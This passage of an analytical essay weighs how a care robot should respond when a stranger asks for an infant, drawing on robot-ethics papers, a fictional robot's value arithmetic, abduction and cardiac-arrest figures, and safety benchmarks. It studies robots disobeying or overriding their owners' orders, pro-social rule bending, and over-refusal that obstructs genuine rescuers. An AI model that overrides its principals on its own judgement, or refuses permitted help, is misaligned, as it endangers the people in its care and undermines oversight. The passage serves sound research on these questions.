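Before accepting an order, a robot could also run the five checks set out in *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015). R781 doesn't run them in the story, but Farrel's demand for the baby shows how they would work.

| Check | What the robot considers | Farrel's demand |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does it know how to do this? | Yes, it can pass an object to a person |
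| Capacity | Is it physically able to? | Yes, its limbs work |
| Goal priority and timing | Can it do this right now? | Yes, though it would have to stop rocking Travis |
| Social role and obligation | Does this person's role oblige it to obey? | No, Farrel is neither its owner nor her delegate |
| Normative permissibility | Would obeying break a principle? | Makes no difference, because it has no obligation to obey |

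The refusal comes from the check on social role. Briggs and Scheutz express the last two checks in a single rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot α adopts φ as a goal if it is obliged to do φ and has no permission to leave φ undone. It is obliged to do φ when a superior wants φ, unless only an administrator may order φ. A designer would surely let only administrators order the robot to hand over a baby, and in R781's household the only administrator would be the mother. Farrel is not an administrator, so the robot has no obligation to hand Travis over, and the rule does not give it that goal.

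Danger enters this rule only as a reason to refuse. If φ might harm someone, the robot has permission not to do it. But nothing in the rule turns danger to a baby into a reason to obey a stranger, so a robot with these checks would refuse the paramedic however ill the baby was. A designer could repair this, because Briggs and Scheutz let obligations come from any number of roles. The repair might read:

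medic(β) ∧ endangered(infant) ∧ want(β, φ) ⇒ obl(α, φ)

This would work, but it is another exception written in advance. Although the checks organise a robot's reasons for refusing, someone still has to think of the paramedic beforehand.

Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the checks with a small humanoid robot standing near the edge of a table. A person told it to walk forward, and it refused because its sonar found no support ahead. When the person repeated the order, the robot replied that this was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and gave the order again, and the robot walked forward.

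The robot had a rule against walking off edges but made an exception on the speaker's word. That is reasonable when the robot risks only itself and the speaker is standing there ready to catch it. A care robot that took "I'm a doctor, he'll be fine with me" on trust would give the baby to anyone who said it. Briggs and Scheutz called the demonstration a proof of concept and planned more systematic tests.

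### The robot outside the bathroom

Ramanayake and Nallur, in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, went further and simulated a robot that can break a rule even when nobody has written an exception to it. They use "pro-social rule bending" to describe how conscientious people who normally follow the rules will break one because following it would hurt somebody.

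Their robot follows an old person who lives alone and records daily activities so that others can spot cognitive problems. At the bathroom door, the resident tells it not to come in. Bathroom visits last 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5, but this time the resident has not come out after 15 minutes. The robot can stay outside, go in, or go to its charging station. Going in would disobey an order about privacy, but the resident may be lying injured on the floor.

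The robot first checks each possible action against its rules. It then scores the action for the resident's autonomy, the resident's wellbeing and its own availability, which depends on its battery. Obeying an instruction scores 1 for autonomy and disobeying scores −0.7. While the resident is out of sight, the wellbeing score for waiting falls with time and drops below zero once the visit has lasted longer than the average plus one standard deviation, here 15 minutes. A last module weighs these values according to the robot's "character", which Ramanayake and Nallur set at 9 for wellbeing and 3 each for autonomy and availability. The module also finds the three most similar cases in a store of past cases with experts' opinions and takes a weighted vote, in which closer cases count for more.

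Hart similarly wrote that a judge with a doubtful case considers whether it resembles a plain case closely enough and in relevant respects. The robot uses a distance formula to make this choice, which a judge would have to defend in public.

Ramanayake and Nallur compared this robot with one that always follows its rules and one that simply adds up the scores. Each step of the simulation stands for 30 seconds. They appear to count steps from the start of a run, which would put step 43 roughly 15 minutes after the resident closed the door.

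| What happens | Rule-following robot | Score-adding robot | Rule-bending robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident comes out after 10 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| Resident never comes out | Stays out | Goes in at step 271 | Goes in at step 43 |
| Resident comes out after 20 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in at step 43 |
| Ordinary visit, but the resident has had emergencies before | Stays out | Goes in at step 82 | Goes in at step 23 |

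When the resident never came out, the rule-following robot waited outside indefinitely and the score-adding robot waited more than two hours. The rule-bending robot might have been in time to call an ambulance. When the resident was merely slow, the rule-bending robot walked in unnecessarily, and Ramanayake and Nallur accept that the other two did better in that case. In a fifth case, with a nearly flat battery, the score-adding robot left for its charger at the first step, while the rule-bending robot stayed near the resident for as long as it could.

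Up to step 43, the robot had exactly the same information about the resident who was slow and the one who never came out. It made the same decision for both, which was right for one and wrong for the other. Adjusting the weights could not have helped it tell them apart. Knocking on the door might have, but the simulation did not let the robot knock.

The comparison is also a little unfair to rules. Ramanayake and Nallur deliberately gave the rule-following robot no rule about long visits, because real sets of rules have gaps. But a careful rule-writer would have added "go in after 15 minutes" and got the same result in the first three cases. The case of the resident with a history of emergencies is better evidence for judgement. The robot went in early, apparently because of the stored cases, since the wellbeing formula still gives a reassuring score at that point. Even this result needs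 caution, because the score-adding robot supposedly entered at step 82, long after a resident on a 10-minute visit should have left.

Outside the bathroom, the robot weighs one value against another and prefers the one weighted 9 to the one weighted 3. But when a stranger wants to take a sick baby to hospital, giving wellbeing more weight doesn't help, because the baby may die of the illness if he stays or be harmed by the stranger if he goes. The robot needs to know how likely each danger is, and it may have few stored cases like this one to judge from.

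### When disobedience does better

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied the general question mathematically. In its model, a person gives a robot a series of orders. She knows what she wants, but sometimes gives an order that isn't the best way to get it. The robot has to learn what she wants from her orders. An obedient robot carries out each order as given, so if a father who always has the bottle warmed to 37 degrees says "73" by mistake, it heats the milk to 73. An inferring robot uses the orders to estimate what the person wants, then does whatever best serves those wants.

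The value of an action *a* in a situation *s* is θ · φ(*s*, *a*), where φ lists the features of the action and θ records how much the person cares about each. Milli and colleagues define the robot's *autonomy advantage* as

Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

A robot that always obeys has Δ = 0, so a robot can do better only by sometimes disobeying. The best inferring robot, which acts on the average of its beliefs about θ, provably never does worse in expectation than an obedient one. Obedience is the best policy only if the person's orders are always right. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains by using its own estimate, though it learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence.

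All this assumes the robot has a correct model of what a person might care about. If the model leaves out a feature that matters to her, Δ can become negative, which means she would have been better off with a robot that just obeyed.

Suppose a mother forbids the robot to give her baby to his father, who is violent. On an invented scale, handing the baby over scores +2 for the comfort of a familiar parent and −10 for the danger, a total of −8, while refusing scores 0. A robot whose model includes comfort but not domestic violence scores the handover at +2, takes the mother's order for a mistake and hands over the baby. Because it tried to work out what she wanted, the result is 8 points worse than if it had simply obeyed her.

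In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features were more mistaken, and were also less obedient than they should have been. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, but it still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

They also tested a safeguard. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and checks how often it would have agreed, based on its own estimate, if each had been the first order it ever received. With the estimation method they recommend, it should agree with almost any sensible first order, so if it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something and it goes back to obeying. This robot did better than one without the safeguard when features were missing from its model, and just as well when none were. They conclude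 that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

A family can't give a robot ten practice emergencies, however. Applying the theorem to infants also raises a more basic problem, because it assumes that the robot and the human share a goal and that the human's orders are evidence about it. Eliza Rambo's orders were good evidence that she wanted a sandwich, a drink and no contact with Child Welfare, but a robot that inferred her wants perfectly would have been no use to Travis. The robot has to estimate what is good for the baby, and a parent's order is evidence of that only to the extent that the parent knows and cares. A robot that errs on the side of obedience also still has to decide whom to obey when a doctor in the kitchen contradicts parents who can't be reached.

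### The arithmetic in R781's log

McCarthy gave his fictional robot numbers instead of an estimate of anyone's wants. These are the ones that matter most for Travis:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Imitating love for Travis, and so saving him | 0.902 |
| A person coming to believe that the robot is a person | −0.900 |
| Travis's death | −0.883 |
| Informing the authorities about what the owner says or does | −1.02 |

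R781 starts from its mother-and-owner's order to love the baby and finds that it can't carry it out, because robots can't love. Its program requires it to verify a requirement when an action's value is below −0.5, so the serious cost of passing for a person prompts a second look. It then finds a non-literal reading of the order, which is to simulate love. Obeying a non-literal reading earns half the credit of obeying the order itself. McCarthy doesn't print the steps that lead to 0.902, but the comparison is simple:

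0.902 − 0.900 = 0.002

The result is positive, so R781 acts. The committee in the story learns that adding 0.05 to the cost of simulating a human, a coefficient called c221, would prevent a repetition. The sum would then be:

0.902 − 0.950 = −0.048

R781 would not have acted, and the paediatrician's evidence is that Travis would have died. The committee splits on whether to recommend the change.

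The other two numbers, −1.02 for informing the authorities and −0.883 for the child's death, may be more disturbing. McCarthy never has R781 compare them, but we can fairly infer that it would let Travis die rather than report his mother if those were its only options. The story attributes the −1.02 to successful lobbying by privacy advocates. It doesn't explain who set the value for a child's death, and quite possibly nobody ever compared the two.

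McCarthy gives no value for letting an unauthorised person touch the baby, and the rule works as an absolute prohibition. If the designers had instead set the penalty for breaking it at 0.900, R781 would still refuse to hand Travis to a paramedic who could prevent a death valued at 0.883. At 0.850, it would hand him over. Whether Travis lived would depend on a difference of 0.05 in a number that someone at Robot Central had entered years before.

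### Whether weights are any less rigid

Critics can fairly object, based on this arithmetic, that a robot that judges by weights is still bound by rigid rules, now in the form of numbers that somebody chose. The child dies whether the robot follows a rule against imitating people or assigns a penalty of 0.950 to doing so. Hart criticised judges who freeze the meaning of a word for settling future cases in advance, "but also in the dark", and the privacy lobby did the same with its −1.02. Ramanayake and Nallur likewise set their 9, 3 and 3 by hand.

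Parents would find numerical weights harder to predict than a rule. They can plan around a list of authorised people, but a mother could read every coefficient in R781 and still not foresee that a sarcastic remark would change its decision. A kidnapper's lie can also override a weight, though not one of Raz's exclusionary reasons.

Defenders of judgement can reply that written exceptions also depend on chosen numbers, such as the temperature at which a fever counts as an emergency and the seconds the robot waits for a parent to answer. With explicit weights, designers can at least test the robot in thousands of imaginary emergencies before it enters a home, and a test that set a dying child against a report to the authorities would have quickly exposed the −1.02. Travis's condition also counted for something in the weighing, but not in the rule on unauthorised people.

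Supporters of letting the robot judge can add that R781 judged badly because it treated a difference of 0.002 as a reason to act. Nobody knows the value of a child's life to three decimal places, so a difference that small means only that the robot can't tell which action is better. A better design would require a wide margin before the robot departed from its rule on its own. If the margin were narrow, the robot would keep trying to reach a human, or take a smaller step that it could reverse, such as letting the doctor examine the baby while it holds him.

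This reply is persuasive, but it greatly narrows the robot's role. The robot now judges only when no exception fits, nobody with authority answers and one risk clearly outweighs the other, rather than whenever a rule seems to misfire. In the kitchen, it can still compare the baby's condition with what it knows about sick infants, and may well conclude that he is in danger. But to compare that danger with the risk of letting the woman drive him away, it also has to know whether she is a doctor, and the baby's readings provide no evidence about that.

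## Telling a rescuer from an impostor, and the cost of each mistake

The four views differ first on whether a robot can tell a rescuer from an impostor. If it can't, there are good reasons to have it refuse every stranger, or to leave the decision to a human who can make enquiries. A robot that can tell them apart has little reason to keep a real doctor waiting while the baby gets worse. Written exceptions depend less on this ability, because although an exception for paramedics requires the robot to recognise one, an exception for a baby who isn't breathing requires only a sensor that detects breathing.

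### Two claims at the door

A stranger who asks the robot for a baby because he is ill is claiming both that there is an emergency and that she has come to help. The robot can check much of the first claim itself by counting the baby's breaths, taking his temperature and detecting smoke. These readings can mislead, since healthy newborns sometimes stop breathing for several seconds. But if she says he is choking while he is babbling, the robot has good reason to doubt her.

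The second claim is harder to check, because the baby would be just as ill if she were a kidnapper. Even her profession doesn't settle it, since being a real nurse doesn't rule out kidnapping and a courier with no qualifications may still save him.

### How sure the robot has to be

The robot will rarely be certain, so a designer has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Let *p* be the probability that the stranger's claim to be a rescuer is genuine, *R* the harm of refusing a genuine rescuer, and *A* the harm of handing the baby to an impostor. Handing him over goes wrong only if she is an impostor, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*)*A*. Refusing goes wrong only if she is genuine, so its expected harm is *pR*. Handover is the better choice when

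(1 − *p*)*A* < *pR*

which rearranges to

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*)

These values are invented, on a scale where the baby's certain death counts as 1. If *A* is 0.2 and *R* is 0.1, the threshold is 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. If the stranger asks only to treat the baby while the robot stays beside him, an impostor can do much less harm, so *A* might fall to 0.02 and the threshold to 0.02/0.12, or 0.17. A robot that is 40% sure she is a rescuer should therefore let her treat him but not take him, which supports the graded permissions described earlier.

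The figure of 0.17 is a little generous, because it assumes that treatment in place does the baby as much good as a handover would. If he needs a hospital, first aid in the kitchen might prevent only half the harm. With the same invented values, the robot then has three options:

| What the robot does | Expected harm | Best choice when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.1*p* | below 0.29 |
| Allows treatment in place | 0.05*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*) | between 0.29 and 0.78 |
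| Hands him over | 0.2(1 − *p*) | above 0.78 |

Being able to allow treatment in place gives the robot a decent alternative to a handover, which raises the threshold for a handover from 0.67 to 0.78. A robot with this option should therefore be stricter about letting the baby leave than one that can only hand the baby over or refuse.

The sensor readings affect *R*. If they indicate only a 50% chance that the baby is ill, refusing a real rescuer does harm only half the time, so *R* drops to 0.05. In the simple choice between handover and refusal, the threshold then rises to 0.8. If the baby is plainly well, as on an ordinary afternoon, *R* is close to zero and the threshold is close to 1, so the robot should follow the strict rule and refuse almost every stranger.

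Comparing the expected harms doesn't support the strict rule in every emergency. The certainty required for a handover depends only on the ratio of *A*, the harm of a wrong handover, to *R*, the harm of a wrong refusal. A parent who demands 99% certainty is treating a wrong handover as 99 times worse than a wrong refusal. Refusing at any probability short of certainty treats it as infinitely worse, which is hard to believe when the baby is dying anyway. A better argument for the strict rule is that a clever impostor can raise the robot's estimate of *p*, the probability that the person is a real rescuer.

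### Moving the estimate

The robot should adjust *p* according to how much more often real rescuers produce a piece of evidence than impostors do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a woman says she is from the ambulance service and the robot starts at *p* = 0.4, or odds of 0.4 to 0.6 (0.67).

She is in uniform. If 90% of real crews wear one and 45% of impostors do, the uniform doubles the odds that she is a real rescuer to 1.33, and *p* rises to 0.57. That is still too low for the robot to hand over the infant.

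The robot then phones the ambulance service on a number it already holds, and the dispatcher confirms that this crew is at this address. If dispatchers would confirm 90% of real crews and 1% of impostors, this confirmation multiplies the odds that the crew is real by 90, to 120, and *p* becomes 0.99. If the dispatcher instead says nobody was sent, the odds fall to about 0.13 and *p* to 0.12, which is too low even to let these people treat the infant.

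The calculation assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. Someone who bought a uniform may also have arranged for an accomplice to answer the phone, so the robot has to choose the number. Calling the dispatcher lends some support to the view that the robot should ask a human, but the dispatcher supplies only a fact, and a rule written in advance could determine how the robot responds. The call doesn't help neighbours or couriers, because nobody dispatched them.

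### Who takes infants

The fullest American figures are in *Analysis of Infant Abduction Trends* (2025), from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearinghouse. It covers 345 babies up to six months old taken by someone other than a parent or guardian between 1964 and January 2025. The 342 incidents, three of which involved twins, took place in homes (152), health care facilities (140) and elsewhere (50). NCMEC recorded the abductor's pretence in 178 of the 342 incidents.

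| Whom the abductor pretended to be | Health care facilities | Homes | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse or other health worker | 66 | 6 | 0 |
| Relative, friend or acquaintance | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| Babysitter or childcare worker | 0 | 24 | 3 |
| Someone buying, selling or advertising | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Social worker or other official | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Other | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 92 | 67 | 19 |

Almost half of these abductors (86 of 178) posed as health workers or officials, so a robot has good reason to distrust a uniform. But most of those 86 did so in hospitals. In homes, where a care robot would work, only 15 of 67 abductors did, while 44 posed as babysitters, friends or relatives.

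The strict view's list of authorised people would stop the false nurse and the false social worker, but a false friend tries to persuade the mother to add her. WSB-TV's *She earned a mother's trust. Then, police say, she kidnapped her baby* (2026) reported in August on a woman near Atlanta accused of kidnapping a six-month-old after befriending the mother. Searchers found the baby safe within hours. If that household had owned a robot with an access list, the woman might well have been on it. Parents could reduce this risk by authorising a new friend to hold the baby indoors but not to take the baby out.

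The figures also give a rough idea of *A*. Twelve of the infants died and 16 are still missing, so more than nine in ten came back alive. Many abductors wanted a baby to bring up and could look after one. Forty-two mothers died, about half of them apparently in attacks by people trying to take an unborn child. NCMEC adds that abductors who come to a home often bring a weapon, so refusing an impostor isn't always harmless, although the formula assumes it is.

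NCMEC warns that its analysis is not a scientific study. The organisation collects cases from the news media and voluntary reports by police and hospitals, and knows what pretence the abductor used in only about half of them. Its table has no row for abductors who claimed the baby was ill or in danger, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Emergencies that leave only minutes

The American cardiac arrest registry CARES (2026) recorded 1,541 cases in 2025 in which emergency crews tried to revive a baby under a year old whose heart had stopped outside hospital from a cause other than injury. Of these babies, 1,438 (93%) were at home and 94 (6.1%) left hospital alive.

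Half of the babies whose collapse the crew did not witness got CPR from a bystander before the crew arrived. Of these, 6.7% survived, compared with 3.3% of those who got no bystander CPR. CPR may not account for the whole difference, because people are more likely to start it if they saw the baby collapse, and those babies do better anyway. Survival was 18.1% when a bystander saw the collapse and 1.8% when nobody did, which was the case for 78% of the babies.

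That last comparison is the best argument in these figures for having a robot watch an infant at all. Some of the babies whom nobody saw collapse were surely beyond help by the time anyone looked, but a robot monitoring a baby's breathing might have raised the alarm in time for others. The alarm would be wasted if the robot then kept the courier from reaching the baby.

HealthDay's *Quick bystander CPR impacts survival for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest in children* (2025) describes a larger study of the same registry, covering 10,965 patients under 18. Bystanders began CPR after a median of three minutes. The odds of survival were 91% higher if CPR began within a minute, 98% higher at two to three minutes and 37% higher at four to five, according to HealthDay's *Kids need CPR more promptly than adults following cardiac arrest*. These are preliminary results from a conference, and they include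 teenagers. They fit the four-minute limit given earlier for brain damage, though *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 review, puts the first cell damage at 60 to 90 seconds.

Choking leaves just as little time. *Do We Actually Help Choking Children?*, a review of the evidence on first aid, describes clearing the blockage before the ambulance arrives as the strongest predictor of survival, and reports that nobody acted in up to half of the deaths. The number of infants affected is much less clear. Accidental suffocation killed more than 1,100 American infants in 2015, but *Sleep-Related Infant Suffocation Deaths Attributable to Soft Bedding, Overlay, and Wedging* attributes 82% of such deaths to suffocation or strangulation in bed. At that share, choking killed at most about 200 infants that year, and probably fewer.

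In England, babies under one account for 40% of cardiac arrests among under-18s, according to the University of Warwick's *First report of child out-of-hospital cardiac arrest in England*.

The American survival figures give a slightly odd result in the formula. If bystander CPR raises a baby's chance of survival by 3.4 percentage points, the harm of refusing the bystander, *R*, is only 0.034, well below the invented 0.1. A smaller *R* means a higher threshold, so the robot would apparently have to be surer of the courier because the baby is likely to die anyway.

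But *A* falls much further, because a stranger pressing on the chest of a baby whose heart has stopped, with the robot beside him, can hardly make things worse. If *A* is 0.001, the threshold is 0.001/0.035, or about 0.03, so the robot should let in almost anyone willing to try. This strongly supports an exception written in advance for a baby who isn't breathing. The robot wouldn't have to judge the courier's character, but it would have to be right about the breathing, since chest compressions can injure a healthy baby.

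### Why one count can't be divided by the other

NCMEC's count of 345 abducted infants over 61 years averages fewer than six a year. CARES recorded 1,541 cardiac arrests in one year, and it reports that its registry covers an area with about 189 million people, a little over half the country. That is roughly 270 cardiac arrests for every abduction. This ratio does not show that a stranger who asks for a baby is genuine more than 99% of the time, so it does not justify letting robots hand babies over freely.

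Neither organisation's figures can be used to estimate *p*, the share of genuine rescuers among strangers who ask for a baby, because neither organisation counts such requests. In most of the cardiac arrests, no stranger asked for anything, and many of the "bystanders" who gave CPR were the baby's own parents. As far as anyone knows, most of the abductors claimed no emergency.

NCMEC also counts only successful abductions, and its count comes from a world where parents, nurses and babysitters guard infants. *JCAHO issues advice on infant abductions* describes how the body that accredits most American hospitals reviewed eight abductions from hospitals. Three of those hospitals discovered that there had been failed attempts shortly before. Abductions may be rare partly because people refuse to give babies to strangers. If so, their rarity doesn't justify a robot that refuses less often.

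The totals depend on definitions too. NCMEC's *Who Would Steal a Baby?* analyses 554 abductions of infants by non-relatives from the 1960s to 2018, against 345 in the later document. Both exclude abductions by parents, which are far more common than abductions by strangers. Neither total is much help in judging the next man who comes to the door of the mother hiding from a violent ex-husband.

The counts do support the weaker conclusion that a rule should not ignore medical emergencies in order to prevent abductions. Across millions of homes, robots would encounter many more babies who stop breathing than strangers trying to abduct one.

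### How hospitals check

Maternity wards have worked on this problem for decades. Staff commonly put numbered bands on mother and baby at birth and compare them when they bring the baby back. NHS Wales' *Prevention of infant abduction* calls for identity bands straight after birth, electronic tags where the hospital uses them, and a yearly drill. It also tells mothers to ask to see staff badges and to go with their babies to tests when they can. NHS Wales' *Policy for the promotion of safety prevention of abduction of babies* requires staff to wear photo badges and challenge anyone they can't identify.

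Some hospitals link the tags to the exit locks. In September 2025, the Brooklyn hospital SUNY Downstate (2025) announced ankle bands that also set off the alarm if someone tampers with them.

Impostors still get through. On 27 June this year, a woman in a hospital coat took a seven-day-old boy from a hospital in Lüdenscheid, Germany. She left him naked but unhurt in a car park, according to Jensen's *Kvinde forklædt som hospitalsansat* (2026). Tageblatt's *Unbekannte Frau nimmt Neugeborenes aus Krankenhaus mit* (2026) suggests that the abduction became clear only after somebody found him.

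An American abduction described by Patient Safety Solutions shows how little staff may check someone in uniform. Staff had seen the abductor on the ward, dressed as a nurse, on at least three days in a row. When they asked why she was there, she said she was visiting a friend, and apparently nobody asked which friend. The only alarm depended on the baby's security band, which she had removed intact. *2 infant abductions show strengths of security systems, but also process failure* (2012) compares a case in which the alarm stopped the abductor with another in which the band was already off and the baby was gone for five hours.

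Relias Media's *Root causes of infant abductions identified* lists reluctance to confront unfamiliar visitors and staff among the causes that hospitals identified after abductions. Here, at least, a robot has an advantage, because it can ask every visitor the same question without embarrassment. This helps both the strict view and any exception that requires proof.

Matching bands have a different weakness, because they can confirm that an adult is a child's parent but not that the parent still has permission to take the child. In one of the eight cases in the accreditor's review, a birth mother took her son from intensive care after the state had taken custody of him.

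The alarms also go off too often. *A Study of an Infant Tagging System in a Maternity Hospital* (Pius, Vinu and colleagues, 2015) recorded 279 infant-tag alarms in ten days at a large Irish hospital, sounding for a total of 13.4 hours, or about 80 minutes a day. The study links frequent false alarms to staff fatigue and mistrust of the system.

In *Addressing Alarm Fatigue in Infant Security*, Barr, Krawczyk and Tattersall counted 777 alerts and alarms of three common kinds at a Pennsylvania hospital between February and June 2019: bands that were too tight, bands that were too loose, and trips off the ward that ran over time. The hospital retrained its nurses, and the count fell 17%, from 482 in the three months before July to 402 in the last three months of the year, which is still more than four a day.

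Abduction is so rare that false alarms on this scale are to be expected. If only one baby in hundreds of thousands is ever in danger from an abductor, even a very accurate tag will produce mostly false alarms. A household robot that phoned the parents about every doubtful visitor would also raise mostly false alarms, and the parents would soon start approving requests without looking, just as the hospital staff in Norway clicked through their emergency overrides. This weakens the case for asking a human every time. A better system would call only about requests to take the baby away.

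Nobody knows how many abductions this equipment prevents. *Ensuring Safe Newborn Delivery Through Standards* (Alsuhaimi and Alkhurayji, 2026) reviewed 27 reports on newborn security and found that most of the technical work took place in simulations or controlled settings. One report described a hospital where the baby's bracelet and the security door both failed. Another found that about two thirds of nurses thought radio tags were effective for tracking babies but only about half accepted the system, which the report attributed to poor training and computer skills.

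### What a robot could check

A robot could begin by checking the visitor's card. It shouldn't rely on the card's appearance, since anyone with a printer can make a plausible badge. A card with a digital signature is much harder to forge, and the robot could verify the signature even with the network down, although someone could still steal or borrow the card.

Even a genuine card may not show that its holder is authorised to handle the baby. *Притворилась медсестрой и похитила младенца* (Zakon.kz, July 2026) relayed a case from Brazil, where police say a hospital technician came in when she wasn't on shift, posed as a nurse and offered to help a newborn's family with medical procedures. The baby's aunt saw her leave a room without him, carrying a large black bag, and found him inside it. A card reader would presumably have confirmed that the technician worked at the hospital, but it would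 have needed the day's rota to establish that she had no business with the baby.

Confirmation from the service that sent the visitor is closer to what the robot needs. A Florida case in February shows how such confirmation can work and how an impostor may try to exploit it. TheGrio's *Florida woman accused of posing as child protective services worker* (2026) reports that a woman told a babysitter she worked for the state's child welfare department and had come to remove a nine-year-old boy. The babysitter refused. According to investigators, the woman threatened to take all four children in the house, then called 911 herself to ask for deputies' help. The deputies came and found that she had no connection with the department.

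The babysitter's response roughly fits both the strict view and the referral view. She kept the child, and people with authority then checked the story. But a robot programmed to be less cautious once a visitor had called the emergency services would have been misled, because the impostor made the call. Asking the dispatcher whether they sent this person to this address for this child would give much better evidence. An emergency service could speed up that check by sending the robot a one-time code that the crew must repeat at the door, but no such arrangement exists yet for household robots.

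Face recognition is very accurate at the narrower task of matching a face to a stored photograph. In the continuing tests run by the US standards agency NIST, the best programs, working with good photographs, fail to match the same person well under 1% of the time when set to wrongly match about one pair of strangers in a million. That would be accurate enough to recognise a grandmother whose photograph the parents had stored. But the robot couldn't identify a paramedic it had never seen this way unless her employer sent a picture with the dispatch. The strangers in those tests also weren't trying to fool the camera with a mask or a video.

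Newborns are harder to recognise than adults. Alsuhaimi and Alkhurayji cite a face recognition accuracy of 87.04% for newborns, or roughly one wrong answer in eight. A robot that has held the baby all day hardly needs to recognise him, but it might have to if an ambulance crew brought back one of a pair of twins.

A voice is now poor proof of identity, at least to human listeners. In an experiment published in 2025, Nadine Lavan and colleagues found that listeners judged 58% of cloned voices to be real, compared with 62% of genuine recordings. An aunt who gets a call in the father's voice asking her to approve a handover could easily be fooled. A robot may judge the voice better or worse than she would, but it can avoid having to by hanging up and calling the father's own number.

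All these checks work best for people in a database. They could bring *p* close to 1 for an ambulance crew on duty, but would barely change it for a passer-by, who is often the person nearest to a choking baby. Better identity technology would therefore mainly help when a crew needs to take the baby to hospital.

### Once impostors know the exception

Parents want to read a robot's emergency exceptions before they buy it, but impostors can read them too. Suppose that before the rule is widely known, 100 strangers claim an emergency and 90 of them are genuine, so *p* is 0.9. Another 50 impostors then learn that this model gives babies to people who claim an emergency, and they make the same claim. Now 90 out of 150 claims are genuine, and *p* falls to 0.6. That is below the threshold of 0.67 in the first example, so the robot should now refuse the 90 genuine rescuers it would have given the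 baby to before.

In the worst case, impostors keep coming until *p* reaches the threshold. The expected harm of handing babies over then equals the expected harm of refusing, and the exception no longer does any good on balance. This is a serious argument for the strict view, because a rule with no exception would never have attracted the extra 50.

Some evidence suggests that abductors adapt. According to NCMEC's account of who steals babies, most infant abductions moved into the community as hospitals tightened their security. The table of pretences also supports this, since abductors posed mostly as nurses in hospitals and as babysitters or friends in homes, choosing roles that people in each place trusted. If robots trust people who report emergencies, some abductors will presumably start reporting false ones.

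The worst case requires many impostors, however, and the American record contains fewer than six abductions by strangers a year. Even if all those abductors had claimed an emergency, they might have made little difference to *p* nationally. The danger is concentrated in particular homes. A violent father who has lost custody needs to learn the rule only once, and he may then try to exploit it every week. It would make sense to let a family facing this threat demand stronger proof before a handover than other families do, without changing the exception for first aid.

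Publicity also weakens some evidence much more than other evidence. If impostors learn to wear uniforms, perhaps 90% of them will have one, the same share as real crews, and a uniform will no longer change *p*. A robot that judged people by how convincing they seemed would get steadily worse as impostors practised. The dispatcher's answer keeps most of its value, because knowing that the robot will phone doesn't help an impostor change that answer. An exception for a baby who has stopped breathing is also little affected, since an impostor who faked that emergency would gain only permission to give first aid.

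## How reliable machine judgement is today

Even after the dispatcher has confirmed who the ambulance crew are, the robot may have to decide whether the baby is ill enough to leave home. The four views also differ on whether a present-day system would decide that well. If it would, written exceptions and phone calls mostly waste time, but otherwise parents have good reason to keep the decision for themselves or for someone the robot can ring.

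A robot can judge badly in three ways. *Misplaced trust* means handing the baby to someone who falsely claims authority. *Obstruction* means refusing a genuine rescuer. *Overstepping* means exceeding its authority when no emergency calls for it, for example by carrying a healthy baby to the neighbours because his mother is twenty minutes late.

Designers can easily reduce one of these errors by increasing another. Nobody can trick a robot that never lets go of the baby, but that robot also obstructs every rescuer. A single "safety" score can hide this trade-off, so it matters which error a test counts.

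### What researchers have tested

Most of the tests examine vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text. Robot developers increasingly use these models to plan a robot's actions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, in which a model judges whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. In one example, a young child is watching a recycling robot, and the instruction is to ignore the child and crush the trash.

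Its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, starts from American hospital injury reports. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) ask which injury is likely, how serious it would be and whether a proposed action would help. One item describes a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell her at once. Other parts use short generated videos, or pictures with a statement of the robot's physical limits.

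Two tests from March 2026 focus on homes. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses videos in which a robot is about to do something dangerous, and scores how promptly a model warns of it. *HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) pairs a picture of a room with an ordinary request, such as heating food in a microwave, which is dangerous if the container is metal. Its set of pictures is also called HomeSafe-Bench.

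| Test | Sample | Scores | Closest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV, March 2025, Sermanet and colleagues | 2,273 instructions in 310 situations | Agreed with people up to 84.3% of the time | Obstruction, if the model calls a good instruction undesirable |
| ASIMOV-2.0, September 2025, Jindal and colleagues | 319 texts, 287 videos, 164 pictures | Broke the robot's stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of the picture tasks | Obstruction, if the model misses an emergency |
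| HomeSafe-Bench, March 2026, Pu and colleagues | 438 videos | 5.36 to 28.42 points out of 100 | Overstepping, if the model warns before there is any danger |
| HomeGuard, March 2026, Lu and colleagues | 512 dangerous and 272 safe pictures | Spotted 44.31% to 90.98% of dangers; wrongly flagged 13.14% to 55.15% of safe scenes | Obstruction and overstepping |

The last column overstates what these tests show, because they measure abilities a care robot would need and not the errors themselves. None of the tests varies who is asking for a child or whether that person has permission. No published test appears to cover a robot that is holding an infant when an unlisted rescuer arrives.

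### Seeing the danger

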